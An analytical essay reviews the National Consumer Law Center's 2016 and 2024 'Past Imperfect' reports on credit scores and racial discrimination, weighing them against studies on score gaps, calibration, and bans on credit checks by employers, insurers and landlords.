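# "Past Imperfect": the National Consumer Law Center's report on credit scores and racial discrimination

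## What the 2016 report argues

*Past Imperfect* is a seven-page policy brief about credit scores and race. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US nonprofit that works for low-income people, published it in May 2016 with the subtitle "How Credit Scores and Other Analytics 'Bake In' and Perpetuate Past Discrimination". NCLC argues that credit scores are based on people's pasts, so using them to decide who gets a loan, an apartment or a job carries the effects of old racial discrimination into the present. NCLC published a revised version on February 27, 2024, with newer figures and more proposals.

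NCLC was founded in 1969 and, according to its own history, *Our Story*, grew out of the legal services offices that the federal government began to fund during President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Its staff write legal manuals, train other advocates, press for policy changes, and litigate. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that in October 2026 NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, sued on behalf of two groups to challenge a new federal rule on lending discrimination. *Past Imperfect* is also a work of advocacy, a short report that moves quickly from explaining the problem to proposing remedies and has a list of studies at the back.

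The 2016 text has no named author. It mentions Chi Chi Wu, an NCLC attorney who specializes in credit reporting, only in its list of resources, for a December 2013 report on consumers whose credit records had suffered in the foreclosure crisis. But the 2024 revision lists her as the contact, and her NCLC staff biography includes *Past Imperfect* among the reports she has led on. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the credit bureaus' trade group, dismissed the revision as "mostly a repackaging of old ideas". That is about right for the causal argument, where whole paragraphs carry over almost word for word, but the list of remedies changed more.

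### Credit reports, credit scores and discrimination law

A credit report is the file that a credit bureau, such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion, keeps on a person's debts and payments. It lists open accounts, amounts owed, late payments, defaults, bankruptcies and who has asked to see the file. A credit score is a number calculated from that file that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, which for most scores means 90 days late.

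The best-known scores come from the company FICO and run from 300 to 850. Herrine's law review article *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* gives the published weights: 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for current debt, 15 percent for the length of the credit history, and 10 percent each for the types of credit and for recent inquiries. The weights include neither race nor the reason for a missed payment, so a borrower who missed a payment after losing a job can end up with the same mark as one who forgot the bill.

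US law has recognized two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, as when a loan officer quotes a Black applicant a higher rate than a white applicant with the same file. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others. For example, a lender might require a credit score of 700 from everyone and so turn away a larger share of Black applicants.

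The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, contained an "effects test" for disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under that test, a disparity alone did not make a practice unlawful, because the lender could respond that the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would meet equally well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes and enforces Regulation B, removed the test effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). NCLC describes a current disparate impact that grew largely out of earlier disparate treatment.

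### From discrimination to a low score, and back

"Past Imperfect" argues that low credit scores and the racial wealth gap reinforce each other. Discrimination left Black and Latino families with less wealth. A family with less wealth has less to fall back on when someone loses a job or falls ill, so it is more likely to miss payments, which lowers its score. A low score then makes loans and insurance more expensive and can cause the family to lose out on a job or an apartment. This further reduces the family's wealth, leaving it with even less to fall back on in the next emergency.

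Income is one factor. According to the 2016 report, Black Americans earned 64 cents, and Latinos 73 cents, for every dollar white Americans earned. But NCLC puts more weight on wealth, where the gap was far wider. Black families owned less than seven cents, and Latino families less than eight, for every dollar white families owned. The friends and relatives a Black or Latino family might ask for help also tend to be short of money.

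NCLC's *Past Imperfect* (2024) updates these figures. Black income is now 76 cents on the dollar, and Latino income is still 73. The typical white family has $285,000 in wealth, compared with $44,900 for the typical Black family (roughly 16 percent as much) and $61,600 for the typical Latino family (roughly 22 percent). The 2016 version took its wealth figures from a 2015 report by the think tank Demos and Brandeis University, while the 2024 version uses a Federal Reserve survey, so the change between them doesn't show that relative Black wealth doubled in eight years. This step of the argument depends only on the wealth gap being much larger than the income gap, which is true in both sets of figures.

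NCLC relies on an investigation by the news organization ProPublica to link wealth and unpaid bills. The investigation found that courts issued judgments in debt collection suits at twice the rate in mostly Black communities as in mostly white ones, even after accounting for income. ProPublica attributed the difference to wealth, since families without savings struggle to find a few hundred dollars for an emergency. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison between neighborhoods cannot show what happened in any one household.

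NCLC then gives three historical examples of how the wealth gap arose. The first is redlining, the refusal to lend in Black neighborhoods. NCLC attributes its invention to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which would not guarantee home loans there. *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color*, a 2013 law review article by Lisa Rice and Deidre Swesnik of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a consortium of fair housing groups, starts the history a little earlier, with the Home Owners Loan Corporation. This federal agency dated from 1933 and shaded the lowest-rated neighborhoods red on its maps. More importantly, Black families missed out on FHA-backed loans. With one, a buyer could put 10 percent down instead of the customary 33 and take up to 30 years to repay. Millions of white families built home equity on those terms.

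NCLC's second example is the early design of Social Security, unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. None at first covered domestic or agricultural work, two of the most important occupations for Black Americans. These programs excluded people by job rather than by race, so the exclusion itself took the form of a disparate impact.

The third is recent enough to appear directly in credit files. Before the foreclosure crisis of 2007–08, lenders disproportionately targeted homeowners of color for predatory mortgages, and the foreclosures that followed, NCLC writes, wiped out nearly $400 billion of those communities' wealth. NCLC's source, a 2010 study by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer research group, projected the losses rather than counting them. Rice and Swesnik quote the study as estimating that Black communities would lose $194 billion and Latino communities $177 billion,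 a total of $371 billion, including the fall in value of homes near foreclosed ones.

The evidence of targeting is stronger. Rice and Swesnik report that in 2005 and 2006, about 54 percent of Black borrowers, 47 percent of Latino borrowers, and 17 percent of white borrowers received subprime loans. These loans carry higher rates and are meant for people with weak credit. The shares alone don't prove targeting, since they could reflect weaker credit, but the Justice Department obtained a $335 million settlement from Countrywide, once the nation's largest lender, over practices that included steering Black and Latino borrowers who qualified for prime loans into subprime ones. NCLC also cites practices it considers current, including biased policing, discrimination in hiring, and cities raising revenue through fines.

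### Two households and one bill

In an invented example, two households each earn $50,000 a year and have identical credit scores. One has $8,000 in savings and the other has $300. Each gets a $2,000 car repair bill.

The first household pays from savings, and its credit report does not change. The second pays the mechanic with money it had set aside for its credit card and existing loan, misses several payments, and its score drops. A year later both households need to borrow $20,000 over 60 months. The lender offers the first 6 percent, or about $387 a month, and the second 14 percent, or about $465 a month. Over five years the second household pays about $4,700 more for the same loan, well over twice the original repair bill. If it could have saved the extra $79 or so a month, it would have had enough for another $2,000 repair in a little over two years.

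No one in this example needs to be prejudiced. The programmer who wrote the scoring formula may never have thought about race, and the lender applies the same price list to everybody. The score may even be accurate, because a household that still has no savings is more likely to miss a payment. Race matters earlier, because it affects the odds of being the household with $300. A white family with $300 would fare no better, but fewer white families are in that position. Leaving race out of the formula, as lenders already must, therefore does not answer NCLC's argument.

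Herrine models the lending half of the loop more formally, using assumptions that favor the credit industry. He assumes that scores are accurate, markets are competitive, and lenders care only about profit. In his model, 100 borrowers with the same score each take a $1,000 loan at 5 percent. Some pay on time and some do not, for reasons he treats as random, and their scores spread out from 350 to 800. The bank then offers the next loan at 20 percent to borrowers with the lowest scores and at 2 percent to those with the highest. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the borrowers with the lowest scores default more often than would be expected from their earlier record alone, and their scores fall further on average.

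In this model, the cycle does not require discrimination, though past discrimination helps determine who starts near the bottom. Herrine acknowledges that the cycle would not get going if lenders could foresee exactly how much a high rate adds to each borrower's risk, because they would charge for it at the outset. He doubts that they can, since borrowers respond differently to the same terms.

There is some evidence that loan terms matter in this way. Rice and Swesnik cite a 2010 working paper by Lei Ding and colleagues, who matched low- and moderate-income borrowers with subprime mortgages to similar borrowers with low-cost fixed-rate mortgages. The subprime borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate of the others. Matching can only balance traits that researchers observe, so unobserved differences between the borrowers may explain some of the gap. The subprime loans also included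 prepayment penalties and adjustable rates, so the gap does not measure the effect of a higher interest rate alone.

### Measuring and deciding

In 2016 NCLC called it a "quandary" that credit scores are useful to lenders and yet perpetuate past inequalities. The 2024 revision keeps that passage and adds that "as a measurement tool, credit scores work well," in that they reveal the inequality that discrimination has produced. This concedes a good deal to the industry. NCLC objects when lenders and others use scores as a "decision-making tool" without considering where the disparities come from, so evidence that scores predict default doesn't answer its objection.

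Elsewhere in the revision, NCLC goes further, writing that scores do not measure behavior or responsibility at all, only financial resources. Its evidence is that scores rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government was supporting household incomes. This suggests that money matters a great deal, but it does not show that behavior counts for nothing. Another explanation for part of the rise is that federal law at the time required lenders that let borrowers postpone payments to keep reporting accounts in good standing as current.

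### Where the idea came from

William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, described the loop before NCLC did, and the revision opens and closes with him. On January 31, 1969, he introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, the law on what credit reports may contain and who may use them. Most of his speech concerned errors, gossip and leaks in credit files (Congressional Record, 1969), but one passage described "a vicious cycle element" in the position of ghetto residents. He said the reputable downtown stores refused them credit because of their bad credit records, so they bought from local merchants, whose prices averaged 60 percent more, according to a federal survey in Washington, DC. In a step that NCLC does not quote, he said many felt cheated and stopped paying, which made their records worse.

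Proxmire's cycle resembles NCLC's, but his was driven by overpriced goods rather than low savings, and he was talking about credit records, not scores. He also thought people were being misjudged on the basis of these records. He told the Senate that the overwhelming majority of ghetto residents met their obligations, and he wanted "more precise methods of credit evaluation" that would identify them. By 2024, NCLC accepted that the measurement worked but still objected to it. Proxmire's bill also did little about the cycle. It gave people ways to learn of and correct wrong information, and it required agencies to discard obsolete entries, but lenders could still act on a recent bad record that was accurate.

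Rice and Swesnik made much of the same argument three years before NCLC, though the 2016 list of resources does not include their article. They add that discrimination can also lower people's scores by limiting which lenders they can borrow from. They compare the borrower to a driver who takes a road test in a car with bad brakes. The examiner accurately records how the driver and car performed together, but blames the driver for all of it. Similarly, they argue, someone's score can be lower because they borrowed from a finance company when no bank would lend to them. Payday lenders do not report loans that customers repay on time, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. People whom banks turn down may also apply to one lender after another, and the inquiries can count against them, though Rice and Swesnik say this last point needs more research.

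Rice and Swesnik disagree with the NCLC's later position on prediction, arguing that existing scores do not adequately predict risk. They cite a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of subprime mortgages, in which the rate of serious delinquency between 2005 and 2007 doubled among borrowers with scores of 500 to 600 and nearly quadrupled among those above 700. These figures show that a high score did not protect against a bad loan in a falling market, but not that high scorers had become the worse risk, because the two groups started from different rates. Scores rank borrowers by risk, and the ranking can remain accurate even when defaults rise at every score level.

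## Do the studies support the argument?

Debates about credit scores and race often mix up four claims: that Black and Latino consumers have lower scores on average, that past discrimination is the cause, that scores predict repayment badly for some groups, and that the use of scores widens the gap. A study can settle one of these without bearing on the others. NCLC's argument depends on every claim except the one about bad prediction, which other critics, including Rice and Swesnik, do make.

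### The gap in average scores

The 2016 report lists eleven studies, dated 1996 to 2012, that found racial disparities in scores. Five compare individuals, including the Federal Trade Commission's study of auto insurance and a 2004 paper from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies. The Harvard paper reported that the median score in 2001 was 738 for white consumers, 676 for Black consumers and 670 for Hispanic consumers. The other six studies compare ZIP codes, neighborhoods or counties. For example, the Woodstock Institute found in 2010 that 54.2 percent of people in mostly Black ZIP codes in Illinois had scores below 620, compared with 16.8 percent in mostly white ones.

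Researchers compare areas because credit files contain addresses but not race. Area data can show that low scores are more common in mostly Black neighborhoods, but not which residents have them. Suppose Black residents average 600 and white residents 700 wherever they live. A neighborhood that is 80 percent Black will then average 620, and one that is 10 percent Black will average 690, so the neighborhoods differ by only 70 points although the racial gap is 100. Area data can also overstate the racial gap if white residents of mostly Black neighborhoods have low scores too.

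The most important study on the list is the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which Congress ordered in 2003. The Board's staff took 301,536 anonymous credit files from June 2003, matched them to Social Security records that gave people's race, and looked at the same files again 18 months later. They ranked the credit scores on a 100-point scale, with 50 as the middle of the population. White consumers averaged 54.0, Hispanic consumers 38.2 and Black consumers 25.6. More than half of Black consumers were in the bottom fifth. NCLC describes the Black average as about half the white one, which is correct for ranks but does not mean that Black consumers had credit scores of 350 when white consumers had 700.

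The staff then repeated the comparison, inferring race from the makeup of each person's census block. The measured Black–white gap fell from 28.4 points to 15.1. If the six area studies are affected in the same way, they understate the gap.

There is no serious doubt that credit scores differ by race. For the 2024 revision, NCLC added median scores from 2021: 730 for white consumers, 673 for Latino consumers and 639 for Black consumers. These come from an Urban Institute report on the Atlanta market, though NCLC presents them as figures for consumers generally. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people and found an even larger gap nationally, with medians of 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans.

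### Accurate scores can still be unequal

A score is calibrated if people with the same score default at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. In the invented example below, two groups have 1,000 members each, and everyone scores either 600 or 750.

| | Score of 600 | Score of 750 | Average score | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 people, 60 default (30%) | 800 people, 40 default (5%) | 720 | 10% |
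| Group B | 600 people, 180 default (30%) | 400 people, 20 default (5%) | 660 | 20% |

This score is perfectly calibrated, yet the groups' averages are 60 points apart. A lender that refuses everyone below 700 will turn away 20 percent of Group A and 60 percent of Group B. Among people who would have repaid, it will turn away 140 of 900 in Group A (16 percent) and 420 of 800 in Group B (53 percent).

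The accuracy of the score therefore doesn't refute NCLC, which objects to how so many members of Group B came to have a 600. But the gap doesn't show that the score misjudges any group. To test for that, a researcher has to compare people from different groups who have the same score.

### What happens at the same score

The Federal Reserve Board found that in every racial group, people with higher scores defaulted less. Across the whole population, 78.4 percent of people in the bottom 30 percent of scores became seriously delinquent on at least one account within 18 months, compared with 1.8 percent in the top 30 percent.

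Scores were not perfectly calibrated, but they understated the risk of lending to Black consumers rather than exaggerating it. Going by their scores, 60.3 percent of Black consumers should have had an account go bad, and 65.9 percent did. For accounts opened during the study, the predicted rate was 18.3 percent and the actual rate was 21.7 percent.

The type of lender and the loan's type, size and interest rate explained almost none of the difference, even though Black borrowers paid more at the same score (0.39 percentage points more on mortgages). This counts somewhat against the view, shared by Herrine and by Rice and Swesnik, that bad terms cause many defaults. It doesn't refute that view, because the test covered only new loans to people who already had the same score, and earlier loans could have helped determine those scores.

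The Board nonetheless supported credit scoring. Scores predicted credit risk within each group, and they were cheap, quick and consistent, which probably made credit easier to get and left less room for a loan officer's prejudice. Its staff also checked whether items in credit files were standing in for race. They built their own scoring model, then re-estimated it using only white consumers. An item that had helped predict risk only because it was correlated with race would have lost weight in the all-white sample, but the scores hardly changed.

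This is good evidence against hidden racial proxies, but it doesn't address NCLC's argument. Missing a payment for lack of savings predicts default among white borrowers too, so it would easily pass the test.

Newer data on calibration show the same pattern. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment over the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people. In 2022, the company behind VantageScore, FICO's main competitor, had reported no such difference for its score, but it had used ZIP codes in place of individual race. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they used ZIP codes, and concluded that this substitution was the main reason the difference had disappeared.

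They also estimate that if scores took account of what race adds to the prediction, the Black–white gap would grow from about 100 points to about 130. Making scores better calibrated across races would therefore probably widen the gap. However, this measure of delinquency covers all sorts of accounts, including unpaid utility bills, so it doesn't directly measure what a lender would lose on a new loan. Among mortgage applicants, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found no evidence of miscalibration.

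### Scores that sort some people poorly

A score can be accurate for a group on average and still not separate its safer members from its riskier ones. Suppose half the people with a certain score have a 5 percent chance of default and the other half have a 35 percent chance. A prediction of 20 percent is correct for the group as a whole, but it is four times the actual risk for the safer half.

Blattner and Nelson found a problem of this kind in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). They tested how well a widely used VantageScore model predicted later default among mortgage applicants, and its fit was 7 to 9 percent worse for minority or low-income applicants. Lenders never see how rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so the researchers looked at how those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. Part of the problem is that credit files with few accounts make it hard to distinguish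 reliable minority borrowers from riskier ones.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, attribute more of the problem to the scoring models. They used credit files for a national panel of one million households from 2004 to 2015. They trained a machine learning model on one quarter's files, using the same kind of information as conventional scores, and tested its predictions on files from two years later. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, their model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 91 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a conventional score.

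They estimate that the conventional score put 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category. The figure was 47 percent for subprime borrowers and 70 percent for those in the next category up, "near prime", but 26 percent for those with the best scores. Mistakes went in both directions. Among subprime borrowers, 22 percent defaulted at rates typical of near prime and 15 percent at rates typical of the category below, "deep subprime".

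Albanesi and Vamossy report that their model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and in most cases ranked minority borrowers higher. Their data included ZIP codes but not race, so the racial part of this finding needs the same caution as the area studies on NCLC's list. The result for borrowers with low scores does not depend on race. It qualifies the 2024 revision's statement that scores "work well" as a measurement tool, because scores work well enough to rank the population but less well for the people whose applications are most likely to be in doubt.

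### Does past discrimination explain the gap?

None of the eleven studies, as NCLC summarizes them, tests what caused the gap. The Federal Reserve Board did adjust for some differences between the groups. In its sample, the Black–white gap fell from 28.3 points to 22.8 after adjustments for age and marital status, to 18.7 after adding estimates of income, and to 13.4 after adding the average score in each person's census tract. The Hispanic–white gap fell by a larger share, from 15.7 to 3.9. But adjusting for neighborhood can remove some of the effect of segregation, which NCLC wants to count. The Board had no data on individuals' wealth or employment history, and said its study offered almost no insight into cause and effect.

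NCLC argues that discrimination leads to low wealth, which leads to missed payments. The link between missed payments and the score gap is well supported. When Bakker and colleagues reweighted Black consumers' files so that late payments were as common as in white consumers' files, 65 percent of the gap disappeared. They attributed about another 12 percent to young people being added to other people's credit cards. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of white people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill in the previous four years, most often a phone, utility or similar bill.

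The link between wealth and missed payments is harder to establish. The 2016 report relies mainly on ProPublica's finding about debt judgments, which suggests that income alone is not the explanation. But a creditor has to sue to get a judgment, so the rate of judgments also depends on which companies lend in a neighborhood and how readily they go to court.

The 2024 revision also cites the rise in scores during the pandemic. NCLC gives no figures for it, and even a rise caused entirely by government aid would not help explain the racial gap unless Black and Latino consumers gained more than others. *Student Loan Delinquency Spikes to Record 25 Percent Under Trump*, by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, reports a more recent drop, averaging 57 points among borrowers with delinquent student loans over the first three quarters of 2025. It blames much of the drop on federal policies that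 kept these borrowers out of affordable repayment plans. Public policy can clearly affect scores, but a drop among people who had fallen behind on their loans is little evidence about race.

A randomized trial would be a better test, and one that Bakker and colleagues cite is discouraging for NCLC. People received $1,000 a month for three years, with no significant effect on delinquencies. Monthly income is not the same as savings or inherited wealth, but if a lack of cash were the main reason for missed payments, that much money over three years should have made a visible difference.

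Their own analysis also suggests that money plays a limited role. Income in people's twenties accounted for about 15 percent of the Black–white gap in repayment. Using detailed income histories raised this to 19 percent, and adding survey data on wealth, for about 7,200 people, raised it to 33 percent. Bakker and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because people with more money tend to have other advantages that help them repay. I would be cautious about the wealth figure, since people make mistakes when reporting their assets, which usually makes wealth look less important than it is.

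The gap also persisted among people who earned more than $300,000 in each of five years, although anyone who earns that much in their early twenties is unusual in other ways.

Relatives and friends matter too, as NCLC suggests. In a survey of 754 people aged 22 to 30, Black respondents gave financial help more often than white respondents and were less able to borrow from people they knew. Differences in how much and how often people gave help accounted for a meaningful part of the racial gap in being behind on bills. Bakker and colleagues doubt that family obligations explain most of the gap.

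They find that childhood matters more. Children who moved to a county where people usually repaid their debts were more likely to repay as adults, and the effect grew with each year they spent there. Within the same family, the younger child, who had spent more of childhood in the new county, was more likely to repay than the older one. From these comparisons, they estimate that growing up in a place accounts for about half of the differences in repayment between hometowns, and that little of this effect comes through adult income. The racial gap in credit scores also varies by where people grew up. It is 53 points among people from Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and 92 among those from DuPage County, Illinois.

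One possible explanation is that children pick up financial habits from the people around them. Bakker and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and call it "culture", stressing that they do not mean anything innate. The 2016 report flatly rejects "cultural differences" as an explanation. The disagreement is real but narrower than it looks, because habits can be a response to discrimination, which helped determine where Black families could live and which lenders served them. Bakker and colleagues mention the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, a nineteenth-century bank for formerly enslaved people, as the kind of event that may affect a community's financial behavior for generations. Past discrimination could therefore explain much more of the gap than present wealth does, but nobody has measured how much.

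### Does the use of scores widen the gap?

According to the 2024 revision, the discrimination reflected in credit histories causes communities of color "to fall even further behind". The ideal test would compare borrowers before and after lenders adopted scoring. The Federal Reserve Board could not do this because scoring had been common for decades. Instead, it used household surveys from 1983 to 2004, when general-purpose credit scores were spreading. Borrowing rose in nearly every group, but the differences between groups mostly changed little or grew. Deregulation and new technology were also changing lending in those years, so the surveys cannot show whether scoring was responsible for these differences.

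Changes in individual scores are mixed evidence for the argument. Over the study's 18 months, scores rose for 71 percent of people who started in the lowest tenth, whereas a simple downward spiral would have lowered them. But people at the bottom of a ranking have little room to fall, and the recovery was weaker for Black consumers. The lowest tenth was the only one in which most Black consumers' scores rose, while most white consumers' scores rose in every tenth except the top three.

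Bakker and colleagues put the credit score gap at 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60, so it barely changes with age. If each expensive loan pushed Black borrowers' scores further behind, the gap should be wider among older people. A stable gap fits the milder claim that scoring perpetuates inequality, since the gap might otherwise have closed with age. High interest rates could also reduce a family's wealth year after year without lowering its score, as long as the family keeps making its payments.

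## Proposals to limit the use, price and memory of credit records

If using credit scores keeps an old gap from closing, one remedy is to use them less. NCLC wants to stop landlords and insurers from relying on credit records and to severely restrict their use by employers. It would also limit what lenders charge people with low scores, remove negative records sooner, and create a public registry as an alternative to the credit bureaus. The ban for landlords, the 36 percent cap on interest and the public registry first appear in the 2024 revision. The other proposals go back to 2016.

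### Credit checks by employers

Both versions say there is no evidence that credit history predicts job performance, and that employers, with very few exceptions, should not use credit reports. In *A Biased, Broken System*, her testimony to a House committee, Wu (2021) added that credit checks trap unemployed people, who fall behind on their bills after losing their jobs and then have a harder time finding work because of the late payments. She reported that 31 percent of employers used credit reports, down from 47 percent in 2012. She also quoted a researcher who had found "few convincing correlations" between personal finances and employee behavior. This finding is weaker than Wu's own statement that people with damaged credit are no more likely to be bad employees or to steal.

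Several states have restricted these checks, so economists can compare job seekers before and after. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) followed unemployed people in a national survey from 2008 to 2013, when ten states introduced bans. They could not see credit reports, so they looked at people who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses. In states with bans, this group's job-finding rate rose by about 28 percent relative to similar people elsewhere. Someone facing the average 26 weeks of unemployment would therefore find a job roughly seven weeks sooner and earn about $3,700 more. The gain appeared only among people looking for the kinds of jobs the bans covered, and those who found work kept it longer.

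The results are worse for Black job seekers. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) estimates that the bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary separations among Black new hires by 4 points. This is surprising because Black applicants have worse credit on average and should gain when employers cannot see it. Bartik and Nelson argue that this average matters less than the screening tools employers use instead, such as interviews. They estimate that the errors in these tools are about 60 percent larger for Black applicants than for white ones.

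Suppose, for simplicity, that applicants' true ability varies as much as the errors in white applicants' interviews. If a white applicant scores 10 points above average in an interview, a sensible employer will estimate their ability at 5 points above average, because about half of the difference is likely to be error. With errors 60 percent larger, the same score from a Black applicant supports an estimate of only 2.8 points above average. A clean credit report could make up some of the difference, but employers couldn't use it under a ban.

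Ballance, Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* found that employers also asked for more education and experience after the bans, as substitutes for credit checks. Employment rose in neighborhoods with average scores below 620 but fell in relative terms where the average was between 630 and 650. On balance, Black workers, people under 22 and those with mid-to-low credit scores did relatively worse.

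These findings can all be true, because people in financial trouble and Black job seekers are overlapping but different groups. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job seekers in the states with bans to test Bartik and Nelson's result. They also found no significant change in overall employment, and could not rule out that small losses among other job seekers offset the gains. The bans seem to help people with money problems find work. NCLC proposes them to reduce racial inequality, but they look much weaker for that purpose and may do harm.

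The rise in involuntary separations is also evidence against the claim that credit reports give employers no useful information, because hiding uninformative reports should not have led to worse matches. But Friedberg and colleagues found no decline in the quality of matches, so the question is not settled.

Shepard (2014), in *Seeking Solutions to Financial History Discrimination*, doubts that bans can keep credit histories hidden from employers. Applicants with excellent credit have a reason to mention it. Employers may then suspect those who stay silent, so people with fairly good credit mention theirs too, and eventually employers take silence as a sign of bad credit. The laws also exempt many jobs, commonly in finance and management.

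States are still adopting bans on employers' use of credit history. New York's ban took effect on April 18, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York State to Prohibit Employers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information* (2026). It forbids employers to request or use an applicant's or employee's credit history unless a narrow exemption applies. The House passed a national restriction in January 2020, but it did not become law.

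### Car insurance

Car insurers use scores built from credit reports to predict claims rather than missed payments. They have suggested that people who are reckless with credit may also be reckless drivers. NCLC's explanation is that people with little money file claims for losses that others would pay for out of pocket. If so, a low score indicates a lack of money rather than bad driving. NCLC says insurers should not penalize people for making claims they are entitled to make. The 2024 revision calls for a complete ban on using credit information in insurance.

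The main evidence is the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), which Congress ordered. The commission's staff used 2000 and 2001 policies from five companies with 27 percent of the market. After adjusting for driving history, age and other standard factors, they found that customers in the lowest-scoring tenth were about 1.7 times as likely to have a property damage liability claim as those in the highest-scoring tenth.

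This type of insurance pays for damage that customers do to other people's property, which makes it a difficult case for NCLC. Drivers can leave a dent in their own car unrepaired, but the owner of another car will usually want it fixed. A driver with savings might still pay the other owner privately instead of involving the insurer. If that were the main reason for the difference, low scorers should have had more small claims and a lower average claim, but the average size hardly varied with the score. The Federal Trade Commission mentioned the small-claims explanation but did not test it directly.

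It tested whether low scorers had more accidents because they could not afford to maintain their cars. If so, scores should matter less for new cars, which have had little time to develop faults. Among owners of the oldest cars, customers with the lowest scores were 1.81 times as risky as those with the highest. Among owners of the newest cars, they were still 1.68 times as risky, so maintenance explains little of the difference. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that it could not say why scores predict claims, so the insurers' explanation remains unproved too.

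In *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016) studied households that had bought both car and home insurance from one company, using the insured value of the home as a sign of income. They found that the scores did not simply stand in for income. However, the sample left out people without home insurance, and the owner of a valuable house may not have cash for a repair.

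The Federal Trade Commission estimated that using credit scores in insurance raised predicted claim costs by 10 percent for Black customers and 4.2 percent for Hispanic customers, and lowered them by 1.6 percent for white customers. If premiums follow predicted costs, a policy that would cost $1,000 without scores costs the average Black customer $1,100 and the average white customer $984. Adjusting for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income only reduced the increase for Black customers to 8.9 percent, so the scores were not mainly a proxy for race. The commission's staff tried but failed to build a score that predicted claims well with smaller racial gaps.

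Wu attacked the study at the time for playing down its findings about race, in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007). One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the insurers' data, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores*. The staff had compared those data with a separate industry database of claims and found a generally similar pattern for the same year.

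A ban on using credit scores to set car insurance premiums would lower premiums for people with low scores and raise them for people with high scores. Such a ban is workable, since California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New Jersey did not allow the scores between 1996 and 2003. It might also keep more drivers insured. The ratio of claims involving uninsured drivers to bodily injury claims rose in states that allowed scores and fell slightly in those four. But much of the change came before scores could have affected most people's premiums.

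### Rental housing

In 2021 Wu asked Congress to "severely restrict" landlords' use of credit reports, and the 2024 revision calls for a ban. NCLC reports that as many as 90 percent of landlords use credit history to screen tenants, and that most want a score of at least 620.

NCLC objects mainly that landlords use scores for something they were not designed to do. Someone who falls 90 days behind on a debt may still pay the rent, because people in financial trouble often pay rent first to avoid losing their home. NCLC says no quantitative study shows that credit information predicts a successful tenancy.

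Friedberg and colleagues cite surveys in which struggling families often put rent first, which supports NCLC. However, 78 percent of the unemployed people in their sample who could not meet essential expenses had missed a housing, utility or telephone payment. Someone who is behind on a credit card may well be more likely to fall behind on rent, even if the link is weaker than for another loan. Without studies, landlords have not shown that a cutoff of 620 is reasonable, but credit history may still be useful to them.

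Refusal can cause severe harm. Wu cited a 2018 survey in Norcross, Georgia, where nine of the city's 14 hotels, motels and extended stays had become mainly residential. Seventy percent of respondents were Black, and many named bad credit as the biggest barrier to permanent housing.

Landlords who could not see credit reports might ask for higher incomes or larger deposits instead, and people without savings would struggle with both. Patty and Penn's *Ban The Box?* (2022) uses a theoretical model of hiring to show that hiding information about applicants can help both sides, harm both, or help one at the other's expense, and they say the results have implications for landlords' credit checks too. The experience with employers is a reason to test a ban on landlords' credit checks before assuming that it would help Black renters.

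### Interest rates

With risk-based pricing, lenders charge higher rates to people with lower scores. In 2016 NCLC proposed to "restrict or even eliminate" it. In the 2024 revision, NCLC proposes only to "restrict" it, and also calls for a rate cap of 36 percent on small loans and a lower cap on larger ones.

Lenders say they need higher rates to cover losses. Suppose a lender pays 5 percent for its own funds, makes one-year loans, and gets nothing back from borrowers who default. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the interest rate *r* at which the lender breaks even is given by:

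(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.05

The lender needs to charge 10.5 percent interest if 5 percent of borrowers default, and 31.3 percent if 20 percent default. Under a 36 percent cap, it would lose money on any group in which more than about 23 percent default, so it would probably stop lending to them.

NCLC responds that high rates cause some defaults, since a larger payment leaves the borrower less room for an emergency. If charging 31.3 percent pushed defaults from 20 to 25 percent, the lender would need to charge 40 percent to break even, which could push defaults higher still. A cap might stop this climb, but the lender would break even at a lower rate only if defaults fell far enough. At 20 percent interest, no more than 12.5 percent of borrowers could default.

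The size of this effect is uncertain. Ding and colleagues' comparison of mortgages suggests that loan terms matter a great deal, but the Federal Reserve Board found that they explained almost none of the extra defaults among Black borrowers at the same score.

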